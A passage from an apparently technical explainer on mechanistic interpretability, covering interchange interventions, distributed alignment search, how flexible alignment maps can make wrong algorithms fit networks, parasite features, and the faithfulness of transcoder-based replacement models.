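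DAS never changes the network's weights. It returns the best rotation it found for the algorithm being tested, so researchers can run it separately for each rival and compare the results. Because the search fits the rotation to the algorithm's predictions, researchers need controls, especially when the map isn't restricted to rotations. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights. It couldn't raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because a wide random layer contains many directions to choose from.

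### Three candidates for hierarchical equality

The main experiment in the 2023 paper used the task from the hand-built example, in which the answer is True if two pairs of objects both match or both fail to match. This time the researchers trained the network, which had three layers and learned the task perfectly. They tested three algorithms, all of which solve it:

- One works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.
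- Another works out only whether the left pair matches and leaves the rest to the final step.
- The last stores the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the final step.

The table gives the best IIA for each, where chance is 50%. The search for the last column could use only groups of whole neurons.

| Stored variables | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Whole neurons, layer 1 |
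|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Left equality relation | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The second algorithm is a coarser version of the first, so the two are compatible. Their scores are nearly equal, as we should expect if both are true. The third conflicts with them about layer 1, and its scores stay close to chance everywhere. Without a rotation, all three would have scored poorly. Even the nearest whole-neuron match to the alignment DAS found reached only 0.73 for the two equality relations. The scores were measured on the same pairs used to learn the rotation, so they are probably slightly too high.

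A high IIA for "the left pair matches" doesn't rule out that the swapped state holds the two objects themselves and a later layer compares them. Swapping both objects also swaps whether they match, so the two hypotheses predict the same outputs. Geiger and colleagues therefore searched the swapped state for a smaller part that held only the first object. They found none, with IIAs of 0.50 to 0.51, which suggests that layer 1 had already compared the objects.

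The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, an early language model, trained here to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a state in layer 9 that seemed to carry the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 100%. But part of that state carried the identity of one word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. Suppose the base pair is "dog" and "mammal" and the source pair is "tulip" and "plant". Both pairs have the same relation, so copying it changes nothing. Copying only the first word gives "tulip" and "mammal", and the relation no longer holds. BERT's state allowed this kind of partial swap, so layer 9 held the two words and the model had not yet compared them. The first description had passed every earlier test because none of them swapped only part of the state.

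### Four algorithms for a price range in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. They prompted it to say yes only if an item cost between two given prices, and it was right 85% of the time. They wrote four algorithms that would solve the task perfectly, each with a different intermediate variable, and extended DAS to also learn how many dimensions a variable needs.

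As an illustration, let the base be a range of $3 to $7 with a price of $4, and the source a range of $5 to $9 with a price of $8. Both answers are yes. After the swap:

- An algorithm that stores "the price is above the lower limit" predicts yes, because this is true in both prompts. Adding a second variable for the upper limit doesn't change the prediction.
- An algorithm that stores the middle of the range gets $7 from the source. The price of $4 is now $3 away from the middle, more than half the width of the range, so it predicts no.
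- An algorithm that stores the whole range compares $4 with $5 to $9 and also predicts no.

| Stored variable | Prediction in the example | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the lower limit? | Yes | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Above the lower limit? Below the upper limit? | Yes | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Middle of the range | No | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole range | No | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

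Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the limits. The gap between 0.90 and 0.86 is no reason to prefer the first algorithm to the second, because they again differ only in detail and aligning two variables at once is harder than aligning one.

They were more cautious about the other two. A low score may mean that the variable exists in a form that a rotation can't isolate. They also tested only seven of the 32 layers, and only tokens from the first digit of the price onwards. Alpaca has to keep some record of the range to use it, and that record may be on the earlier tokens that state the two limits. The result is therefore evidence against the model carrying the range forward as a single unit.

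The robustness checks are the strongest part of the study. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation on prompts with one fixed range and tested it on another, and the best IIA went from 0.94 to 0.95. It was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the prompt and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". By contrast, DAS reached up to 69% on a copy of the architecture with random weights, barely more than the 66% from always giving the most common answer. That alignment fell to 0% on every robustness check.

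### Two ways to track a series of shuffles

Later work applied the same reasoning to rival algorithms that are harder to tell apart. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to read up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects and give the order after each shuffle. They considered four algorithms and found evidence for two.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring shuffles. Each position holds the combined effect of two shuffles after one layer, four after two layers, and eight after three, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles. The parity-associative algorithm first computes the parity of the whole series, which is whether the overall reordering takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps. This is easy to compute because it depends only on how many of the shuffles are odd. With three objects, knowing the parity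 cuts the six possible orders to three. The model then combines neighbouring shuffles to find the rest of the answer.

To distinguish the rival algorithms, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in a series and ran the model on the altered series. At one layer, they restored the original activations for the first few positions and measured how far the prediction moved back towards the original answer. In a series of eight shuffles, the associative algorithm's final answer gets the first shuffle's information from position 1 at the start, position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. If the model uses this algorithm, the number of positions they must restore to recover the original answer should double with each layer.

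What the parity-associative algorithm predicts depends on the altered shuffle:

- If the original and altered answers have the same parity, the shortcut gives the same result for both. Only the rest of the answer needs restoring, and the stretch doubles with each layer as before.
- If the parities differ, the wrong parity has already reached the last position within the first few layers. Restoring anything less than the whole series after that leaves the parity wrong.

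Both algorithms predict the same pattern for same-parity pairs, as they do for the source (0,0) in the XOR example, so only opposite-parity pairs distinguish them. Averaging the results from a parity-associative model over both kinds of pair gives a region where the original answer seems to be about half restored. A reader who saw only the average might think the model had half the information on every input, when it had all it needed on some and the wrong parity on others.

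Some trained models showed one pattern and some the other, even when they differed only in the order of their training data. Other evidence supported this division. A simple classifier could read the parity from early layers in parity-associative models but not in associative ones. One attention head in a three-object parity-associative model favoured odd shuffles at 90.1% of the series lengths tested, compared with 3.3% for the closest head in an associative model.

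Li and colleagues describe these patterns as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a model uses a given algorithm, since a different algorithm could produce the same flow of information. The experiment also restores everything stored at several consecutive positions, so it shows when information moves but little about how the model combines it. The researchers did not determine how the parity-associative models combine information, and the method seemed to vary between runs.

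### How larger models retrieve paired words

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tests three rival explanations of how language models answer a question about a list such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". The tests cover nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Earlier studies had mostly concluded that models identify the position of the clause the question refers to and retrieve the answer from there. The paper proposes two alternatives. In the lexical mechanism, the model uses the word in the question to find the word paired with it. In the reflexive mechanism, it uses a pointer to the answer itself.

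The reflexive mechanism is useful because tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", no information about "tea" can reach the token "Tim". To answer who loves tea, the model therefore can't search for a "Tim" token labelled with "tea", and it needs some other way to point to the answer.

Their inputs make every candidate predict a different word:

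- In the base input, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves.
- In the source input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. The question is what Ann loves.

The researchers copied the last token's state from the source to the base at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

| What the copied state carries | Its value on the source | Predicted answer on the base |
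|---|---|---|
| Position of the clause | Second | jam |
| Word in the question | Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the answer | pie | pie |
| Nothing relevant | None | tea |

If the answer is "pie", the state may have held the finished answer rather than a pointer to it. If the base list did not contain "pie", a pointer would have nothing to point to, so the model would still answer "pie" only if the state held the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that a further experiment confirmed that the state held a pointer.

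With 20 clauses, no single mechanism explained the results. In the smallest Gemma model, position determined the answer when the copied position was near the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the predictions but came from clauses close to the copied position, so the model seems to represent position imprecisely there. An explanatory model that combined all three mechanisms reproduced the probabilities of possible next words with 95% agreement.

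Previous studies had found good evidence for the positional mechanism in lists of two or three clauses but weaker evidence in lists of seven. The problem occurs in the middle of a list, so it couldn't have shown up in lists of two.

### What an IIA of 80% can mean

An intermediate score has several possible causes, and the average alone doesn't show which one produced it. Suppose algorithms A and B each predict yes or no for 100 swaps, and they agree on 60 and disagree on 40.

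| | Correct where A and B agree | Where A and B disagree | IIA of A | IIA of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 60 of 60 | 20 follow A, 20 follow B | 80% | 80% |
| Second network | 40 of 60 | 40 follow A | 80% | 40% |

Algorithm A scores 80% in both cases. In the first network, it has no advantage over B. In the second, it wins every swap that separates them, and its failures are ones that B shares. Splitting the score in this way is the first thing to do with it. The possible explanations then call for different checks:

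- *The algorithm is wrong.* It may score well only because it agrees with the right one on most pairs, as the one-alone formula did on 10 of 16. Its score should collapse on the pairs where the two differ.
- *The algorithm is partly right.* It may describe one kind of input and not another, or one variable and not the next. Failures should then cluster on particular inputs or variables.
- *The network uses a mixture.* The swaps that A gets wrong should follow another known algorithm, and the balance should shift with some feature of the input, as it did with position in the list of clauses. If the mechanisms compete within a single run, the answer may match none of them, and it helps to compare the probabilities of all the answers.
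- *The search was poor.* The right algorithm scored 94% in the AND network and 60% in the equality network when the search considered only whole neurons. More dimensions, other layers or new starting points may raise the score. If they don't, that is some evidence against the algorithm, but not proof.
- *The network makes mistakes.* An algorithm that always gives the right answer can't match a network that doesn't. When Wu and colleagues tested Alpaca only on prompts that it had got wrong, the best IIA for the two-limit algorithm fell from 0.86 to 0.71.

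The last point also affects how close an IIA of 80% is to success. Wu and colleagues shaded their charts on a scale from the score of a random rotation (0.60) to the model's accuracy on the task (0.85). The score of 0.70 for the middle of the range is (0.70 − 0.60)/(0.85 − 0.60), or 40%, of the way up that scale, while both limit-checking algorithms score above 0.85. An IIA of 80% would be close to the most one could expect from Alpaca, but in the equality network, which made no errors, it would leave a fifth of the swaps unexplained.

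## Limiting how an algorithm may be mapped onto a network

Every interchange intervention relies on an alignment map. A flexible map can find variables that maps limited to single neurons or rotations miss, but it can also let a wrong algorithm pass the test. With no limit on the map, almost any algorithm passes. Philosophers faced a version of this problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

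### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that early accounts of when a physical object implements a program required only a mapping from the object's states to the program's states. Whenever the program moves from one state to another, the object has to move between the matching states. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this requirement is far too easy to meet, because almost any physical object implements any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them.

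An automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock cools a little every second, passing through temperatures t₁, t₂, t₃ and t₄. If A means "t₁ or t₃" and B means "t₂ or t₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, like the automaton. If A means "t₁ or t₂" and B means "t₃ or t₄", it goes through A, A, B, B. The method works for any object that doesn't repeat a state.

David Chalmers replied that an automaton's rules also cover what would have happened from other states or with other inputs, while Putnam's mapping covers only the temperatures the rock actually had. An implementation has to get these counterfactuals right. But Chalmers found this requirement still too weak, because an object with a dial and a clock can meet it. The dial records the starting state and the clock prevents any combination of dial setting and time from repeating, so each combination can stand for whatever state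 the automaton would have reached.

He therefore also required the object to have separate parts. The state of a combinatorial-state automaton is a list of values. Each value must belong to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the program specifies.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) illustrates the difference with a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. As a simple automaton, the tollbooth cycles through eight states. If three bits store the state, the choice of labels for the states determines how each bit depends on the others. In binary counting, for example, the last bit flips with every coin, the middle bit flips when the last is 1, and the first flips when both others are 1. Other labels make the bits depend on one another in both directions. Hanson and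 Walker designed one circuit with such feedback and one without. Both go through the same eight states in the same order, so they implement the same simple automaton but different combinatorial ones.

Interchange interventions seem to meet both of Chalmers's requirements. They test counterfactuals by giving a variable the value it has on another input. Each variable also has its own neurons or directions, although what counts as a separate part depends on the map.

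### Redrawing the parts

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example based on the equality task, where the answer is True if both pairs of inputs match or neither does. Suppose a system stores L, which is 1 if the left pair matches, and Y, the final answer, which it computes directly from all four inputs. The output copies Y. In a rival description, the system stores L and R, where R is 1 if the right pair matches, and then compares them.

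R equals 1 exactly when L and Y are equal, so (L, Y) can be translated into (L, R) and back without losing anything. Take a base input where only the left pair matches (L = 1, Y = 0) and a source input where neither does (L = 0, Y = 1). The rival description passes the swap of L:

1. Translate the base state into L = 1, R = 0.
2. Replace L with the source's value, which gives L = 0, R = 0.
3. Translate back. L and R are equal, so Y becomes 1.
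4. Run the rest of the system, which copies Y. The output is True, as the rival description predicts.

Overwriting L directly would have left Y at 0 and the output at False. The swap worked because step 3 compared L with R, which the system itself never does. Geiger and colleagues accept either way of dividing up the system, depending on which operations one treats as basic. A researcher who allows this map in effect treats "change L and recompute Y" as a single basic operation.

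### Any algorithm fits any network

In the example, the rival description needed one convenient translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable translation always exists if the map can be any invertible function. For any algorithm and any network that solves the same task, some map gives an IIA of 100%. The proof makes five assumptions:

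- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some state of that layer makes the network choose that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, and still have a spare neuron in every layer.
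- The network solves the task on every input.

The second assumption can fail. The counting network for XOR has the same hidden state for (0,1) and (1,0), which is why no map could make the one-alone formula fit there. But Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting weights gives every input a different hidden state with probability 1. In a small trained network, they checked 1,280,000 inputs and found no two with the same hidden state. The third assumption can fail too, since some language models have tokens they can never rank first, although this seems to be rare.

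XOR is small enough to show how the proof works. Suppose a network keeps all four inputs apart, and we want the one-alone formula to pass:

1. Number the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) from 1 to 4. Let the map translate the hidden state for input k into the list (k, k, k). The first number carries a AND NOT b, the second carries b AND NOT a, and the third is spare. Each number identifies the input, so it also determines the value of the variable.
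2. Take (0,1) as the base and (1,0) as the source. Their lists are (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3), and swapping the second number gives (2, 3, 2).
3. Work out the formula's prediction. On the base, a AND NOT b is 0, and on the source, b AND NOT a is 0, so the output should be 0.
4. No input produces the list (2, 3, 2), so the map can translate it back into any unused hidden state. Choose one that makes the network output 0.

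The map needs an entry like this for each of the 60 mixed lists. The full proof does the same for an infinite list of inputs, one layer at a time. The hidden states never run out, because there are infinitely more of them than inputs and swaps.

Interventions were meant to prevent this sort of result. An older method, probing, trains a small model to read a variable from a network's activations, and it can find information that the network never uses. An intervention tests whether changing the variable changes the output. But the map determines which hidden state the intervention writes, so an unrestricted map can compute the predicted answer itself and select a hidden state that makes the rest of the network produce it.

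The theorem shows only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, and it could be impossible to learn in practice.

### What trained maps achieved

To find out, they trained three kinds of map with distributed alignment search. The identity map leaves the activations as they are and looks for the best set of neurons. The linear map is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The non-linear map is a reversible network, or RevNet. Each of its layers splits the activations into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

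y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂) and y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting G(y₁) from y₂ recovers x₂, and subtracting F(x₂) from y₁ then recovers x₁. The map is therefore invertible however complicated F and G are, and stacking more layers makes it more flexible.

On the equality task, the equality relations were again much easier to locate with linear maps in the first layer than in the third. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the IIA was close to 100% in every layer. On networks with random weights, the most flexible map still scored over 80%, where chance is 50%.

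Another experiment tested whether the maps could identify which of two algorithms a network used. Let p, q and r each indicate whether one of three pairs of objects matches. The formulas (p AND q) OR (q AND r) and q AND (p OR r) always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to encode the first formula's variables in its second layer and another to encode the second formula's, then looked for both sets of variables in each network.

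| Formula the network learned | Linear map, right formula | Linear map, rival | Non-linear map, either formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p AND q) OR (q AND r) | about 100% | about 75% | about 100% |
| q AND (p OR r) | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

The linear map identified the right formula both times, while the non-linear map couldn't distinguish between the formulas. But this comparison favours linear maps, because training had placed each variable in its own set of neurons.

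In a network trained only to solve the task, which formula scored higher depended on the map. With linear maps, q AND (p OR r) scored higher. In the second layer, small RevNets gave (p AND q) OR (q AND r) a nearly perfect score, which the other formula never reached. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network may have first learned q AND (p OR r) in a form that linear maps can capture, and later changed to a non-linear form. If they are right, a researcher who used only linear maps would have chosen the wrong formula.

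### Language models that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues studied indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They looked in the middle layer for the algorithm's one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

With a RevNet as the map, IIA was 100% in untrained models of every size. Sutter and colleagues could also align the algorithm with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, even though these never learn the task. The alignment was less accurate than with the untrained versions. They suggest that late in training these small models' hidden states become too similar for the map to separate easily.

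These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A model can fail the task and still have a high IIA because the map affects only runs with a swap. In those runs, the map can supply a hidden state that produces the right answer. Without a swap, translating the hidden state and then back again changes nothing, so the model gives its usual wrong answer.

In the largest model, a map needed less flexibility to score well as training went on. The model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet scored close to 100% from the start, while RevNets with one or two layers reached that level only later. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training. This is some reason to trust linear maps here, as Sutter and colleagues say, but they could not formalize the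 intuition. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have been solving part of the task itself.

### The algorithm that stayed near 50%

On the equality task, the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object failed with every kind of map. Its IIA stayed around 50% even with the ten-layer RevNet, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists.

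Sutter and colleagues think the RevNet was too small. When they trained it on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, so it could memorise a short list of swaps. With 1,280,000 examples, it couldn't get above 55% even on its training data. No two inputs shared a hidden state, so the network had kept the information, but the states that the map had to separate were extremely close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance they found between the states of inputs with the same two equality relations was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose relations differed. For the raw inputs, the two distances were 0.085 and 0.16.

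This explanation reconciles the result with the theorem, but the failure is also evidence about the network. The same RevNet easily found the equality relations but not the object's identity, because training had almost erased the differences between objects while keeping those between relations. A non-linear map can therefore distinguish some rival algorithms if it is too small to fit them all.

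### Neurons and directions

The simplest restriction allows only neuron-aligned maps, in which each variable has its own neurons. This assumes that single neurons are the network's natural units. Most evidence for this assumption is indirect, such as individual neurons with unusually large activations. The restriction blocks the redrawing in the equality example, but it also rejects correct algorithms whose variables are spread across several neurons. In the small AND network, for example, each variable combined both neurons.

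Linear maps rely on a weaker assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network stores information in linear subspaces, such as directions or planes, that may each span several neurons. A rotation can isolate any such subspace, but the proof requires a map that assigns a separate hidden state to every mixed list, which a rotation can't do.

Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that some information is not linear. They don't all count equally against linear maps:

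- Engels and colleagues found that language models place the days of the week on a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers on a helix. These results show that a variable may need more than one direction. But a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate the plane and swap all of it. Olah and Jermyn accordingly argue that features with several dimensions are compatible with the hypothesis.
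- White and colleagues found that a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure from a language model better than a linear one with the same number of parameters. This shows how the information is arranged but not whether the model uses it in that form.
- Csordás and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence often store each item at a different scale instead of in a different direction.

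The last finding is the hardest to reconcile with linear maps. Suppose one direction holds 10x + y, where x and y are digits, so 37 means that x is 3 and y is 7. Copying the activation along this direction replaces both digits. Replacing only one requires a non-linear map that splits the number into its digits, which no rotation can do. Restricting the search to linear maps would therefore reject a correct description of this network. But the evidence comes from recurrent networks on an artificial task, so we can't infer from it how often transformers store information this way.

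### Parasite features

Even a rotation can create a variable that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a false rule of English in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". They give an ordinary language model an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output.

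As a made-up example, let g be the new neuron's activation, which is −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. Let n be the value along the direction that controls the verb, where a negative value gives "is" and a positive one gives "are". "The man next to the counter" has g = −1, and "The woman next to the counter" has g = 1. Both have n = −½, so both continue with "is".

A rotation can pick out the diagonal direction halfway between g and n. Copying the activation along that direction from the second sentence to the first adds 1 to both g and n. The first sentence now has g = 0 and n = ½, so the verb becomes "are". The false rule predicts this result, although gender never affects the verb when the model runs normally.

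A parasite feature joins a direction that separates the inputs by some property with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Trained models often contain both kinds of direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found parasite features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a high IIA is necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network uses a variable. Identifying parasite features requires a way to tell when two directions are unrelated in the network's normal operation, and they acknowledge that "unrelated" is hard to define.

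In the small example, one more kind of swap, between a base and a source that both have feminine subjects, reveals the mistake. This swap changes nothing, so the verb stays "is", but the false rule predicts "are". Test sets should therefore include pairs in which the variable has the same value.

In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion, in which a swap changes the output through a direction that is inactive in normal runs. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction isn't necessarily a problem. Their reply doesn't settle the question of parasite features, where the direction that changes the output is normally active and the mistake is to connect it to an unrelated property.

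### Untrained networks and new inputs

Researchers can also measure how much of a score the map could achieve by itself. In a random-network control, they train the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same examples and training time. The control assumes that the random copy doesn't implement the algorithm, which is usually a safe assumption, although Méloux and colleagues found small random networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

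In the Pythia experiment, the RevNet scored 100% on the untrained models, so its score on a trained model was no evidence that the model implements the algorithm. A low score on the untrained copy would show that the map depends on something the network learned. But this could be a parasite feature, because training also creates directions that reliably change the output. Testing on an untrained copy can therefore detect a map that is too powerful, but not a false connection between two real directions.

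Another kind of check is to test the map on new inputs, and the result depends heavily on how new they are. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test data shared no sentences but used the same names. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the RevNet no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still scored 100%, and the linear map also did reasonably well. The perfect scores on untrained models therefore seem to depend on testing the map with names from its training data.

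Testing a map on held-out sentences is the best available response to the theorem. There is a map that is perfect on every possible sentence, including the held-out ones, but training on a limited sample is unlikely to find it unless the network treats new inputs like old ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that considering generalisation and prediction is the most useful way to decide which maps to allow.

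The evidence is still thin. The test with separate names covered one algorithm and one size of model, and it compared a trained model with an untrained one. Researchers usually have to choose between rival algorithms for the same trained model, and the test did not make that comparison. If a trained model handles new names well, a flexible map might generalise to them even for a wrong algorithm. Researchers also have to decide what to hold back. New names, for example, test whether a map has memorised names, but not whether it depends on the sentence template.

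### Accuracy and complexity

The last remedy is to try maps of increasing complexity and report the score for each. This avoids assuming that information is encoded linearly, but it needs a measure of complexity and a way to weigh complexity against accuracy. Researchers who used probes debated how to do this around 2020. Some tested whether a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, some plotted accuracy against complexity, and others counted the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that the debate was never resolved.

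Knowing that a map is linear is also not enough to judge its complexity, because a large rotation has far more room to overfit than a small one. A rotation of d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 adjustable parameters, which is 120 for the 16 neurons in a layer of the equality network but about 524,000 for a layer with 1,024 dimensions.

We could also limit how much a map can magnify small differences. Sun and Toneva define a network's representations using linear maps that cannot make any vector longer. This kind of limit would stop a map from turning a difference of 0.0003 into a difference of 1, so it would exclude variables that the network has almost erased. It would still allow parasite features, since a rotation never changes a vector's length.

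A score can also be low because the map wasn't trained for long enough. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA often stayed low for thousands of steps and then jumped. The researchers found no good alignment for one of five separately trained versions of the 410-million-parameter model, even though that version had learned the task, and they attributed this to the map's training settings. A failed search with a complicated map is therefore weak evidence against an algorithm unless the researcher has tried several starting points and training lengths.

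### What to report with an IIA

An IIA means little without the map that produced it. Researchers should report three things alongside the score:

- The map family, such as single neurons, rotations or RevNets, and the reason for choosing it.
- The map's size, including the number of dimensions it swaps and, for a non-linear map, the number and width of its layers.
- The score that the same family achieves on an untrained copy of the network, with the same training examples, training time and test inputs.

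Researchers should give every rival algorithm the same family and size of map, and use test inputs that differ from the training inputs in a stated way. Suppose an algorithm scores 95% when a rotation maps it onto a trained network. If a rotation of the same size scores 52% on an untrained copy of the network, where chance is 50%, the result depends on something the network learned. If it scores 93%, the map could have produced nearly all of the result even if the network had learned nothing.

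## Checking that the network reaches its output by the steps described

A description can correctly predict a network's outputs, and even the results of some interventions, when the network doesn't follow the steps described. This can happen when researchers trace the steps in a simplified copy of the network, or when an intervention produces the predicted output through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. Researchers call a description mechanistically faithful if its steps match the network's, which is a stronger requirement than matching outputs.

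### A substitute layer that memorises an input

Because single neurons are often hard to interpret, many researchers study a replacement model, in which more interpretable parts replace some of the original ones. A common part is the transcoder, which takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can trace effects through these features more easily than through the original neurons.

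Training pushes a transcoder to match a layer's output with few active features, but doesn't require it to compute that output the way the layer does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note from Anthropic (Olah, 2025), demonstrates this problem using a layer whose computation is fully known. The layer takes the absolute value of each number x in its input, using two ReLU neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x).

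Olah first trained a transcoder on inputs in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, and it learned almost exactly these neurons. He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. This time the transcoder learned a "datapoint feature", which responds to p as a whole and outputs p. The original layer has no such feature, because it processes each number separately.

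A smaller version with made-up weights shows why this can happen. Take three input numbers, none of them negative, and a substitute with four features:

- d = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which adds its value to all three outputs
- f₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which adds its value to the first output
- f₂ and f₃, which do the same for the second and third numbers

| Input | Layer's output | Active neurons in the layer | Substitute's output | Active features in the substitute |
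|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The substitute is right on the first two inputs and needs only one feature for (1, 1, 1), so a penalty on active features favours it. The substitute is completely wrong on (1, 1, 0), but such inputs are rare if most numbers are zero, so they hardly affect its average error. In Olah's transcoder, the features for the first three numbers had also shifted so that they no longer responded to p.

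He found that datapoint features depended on the product of how often p appeared and the strength of the sparsity penalty. Datapoint features aren't always mistakes, since language models very likely memorise some of their training text, and a transcoder should have features for that text. But such a feature by itself doesn't show whether the model memorised the text or only the transcoder did.

### Comparing responses to small changes

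Olah proposes comparing the Jacobians of the two layers. A Jacobian is a table of the rate at which each output changes with each input. At (1, 1, 1), raising x₁ by 0.01 raises only the first output of the original layer. In the substitute, it raises d, which raises all three outputs by 0.01. The two Jacobians therefore differ by 1 in six of their nine entries, and the squared differences sum to 6. Adding this sum to the training loss penalises the datapoint feature even though its output at p matches the original layer's exactly.

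For a large layer, filling in the whole table would take a lot of computing power. Olah instead picks a random direction, compares the two layers' responses to a small step in that direction, and repeats this with new directions during training. In the small example, a step along any one of the three inputs gives a squared difference of 2, and multiplying this by the number of inputs gives the total of 6.

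Comparing Jacobians also ignores differences in notation. The table stays the same if we reorder a layer's neurons, or if we double a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights.

In the toy model, the extra penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly off. Olah describes two difficulties. A transcoder could match the Jacobian using features with large weights that are barely active, which some sparsity penalties penalize only lightly. An exact match may also be undesirable in a real model, because superposition adds small, irrelevant responses. If one concept is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, activating it makes the layer slightly sensitive to those other concepts. Olah calls the work very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

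### Substitutes that skip a step

A transcoder for one layer can differ from the original network only within that layer, because its output has to match the original layer's output before the next layer begins. Olah compares this to two sorting algorithms, which would probably have to be the same if their memory matched after every step.

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses this design partly because it makes circuits shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. Shortening the path is helpful if the seven features only pass on the same information. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen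 features activate a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter circuit leaves out part of its computation.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small Boolean network whose true steps the researchers knew. The transcoder could rewrite a circuit with several steps as a sum of one-step circuits. Suppose, for example, that a network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with the two XORs in the first layer and the AND in the second. The answer is true for only four input combinations. A cross-layer transcoder could have a first-layer feature for each combination that writes the final answer directly into the second layer's output. It would then need no second-layer features, and its circuit would have no link from the XORs to the answer. Overwriting the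 XOR values in the original network would change the answer, which would expose the mistake.

The usual sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty for a feature is tanh(c × length × activation), where the length combines the feature's output weights for all layers, and tanh rises steeply and then levels off at 1. Suppose c and the activation are both 1. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a length of √4 = 2 and a penalty of 0.96. Four features that each write with strength 1 to a single layer have a penalty of 0.76 each, or about 3.05 in total. One early feature that writes to all the layers therefore gets a much smaller penalty than a separate feature for each step.

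### Testing an attribution graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues use their replacement model to draw attribution graphs, each for a single prompt. A graph's nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens, and its links represent the direct effect of one node on another.

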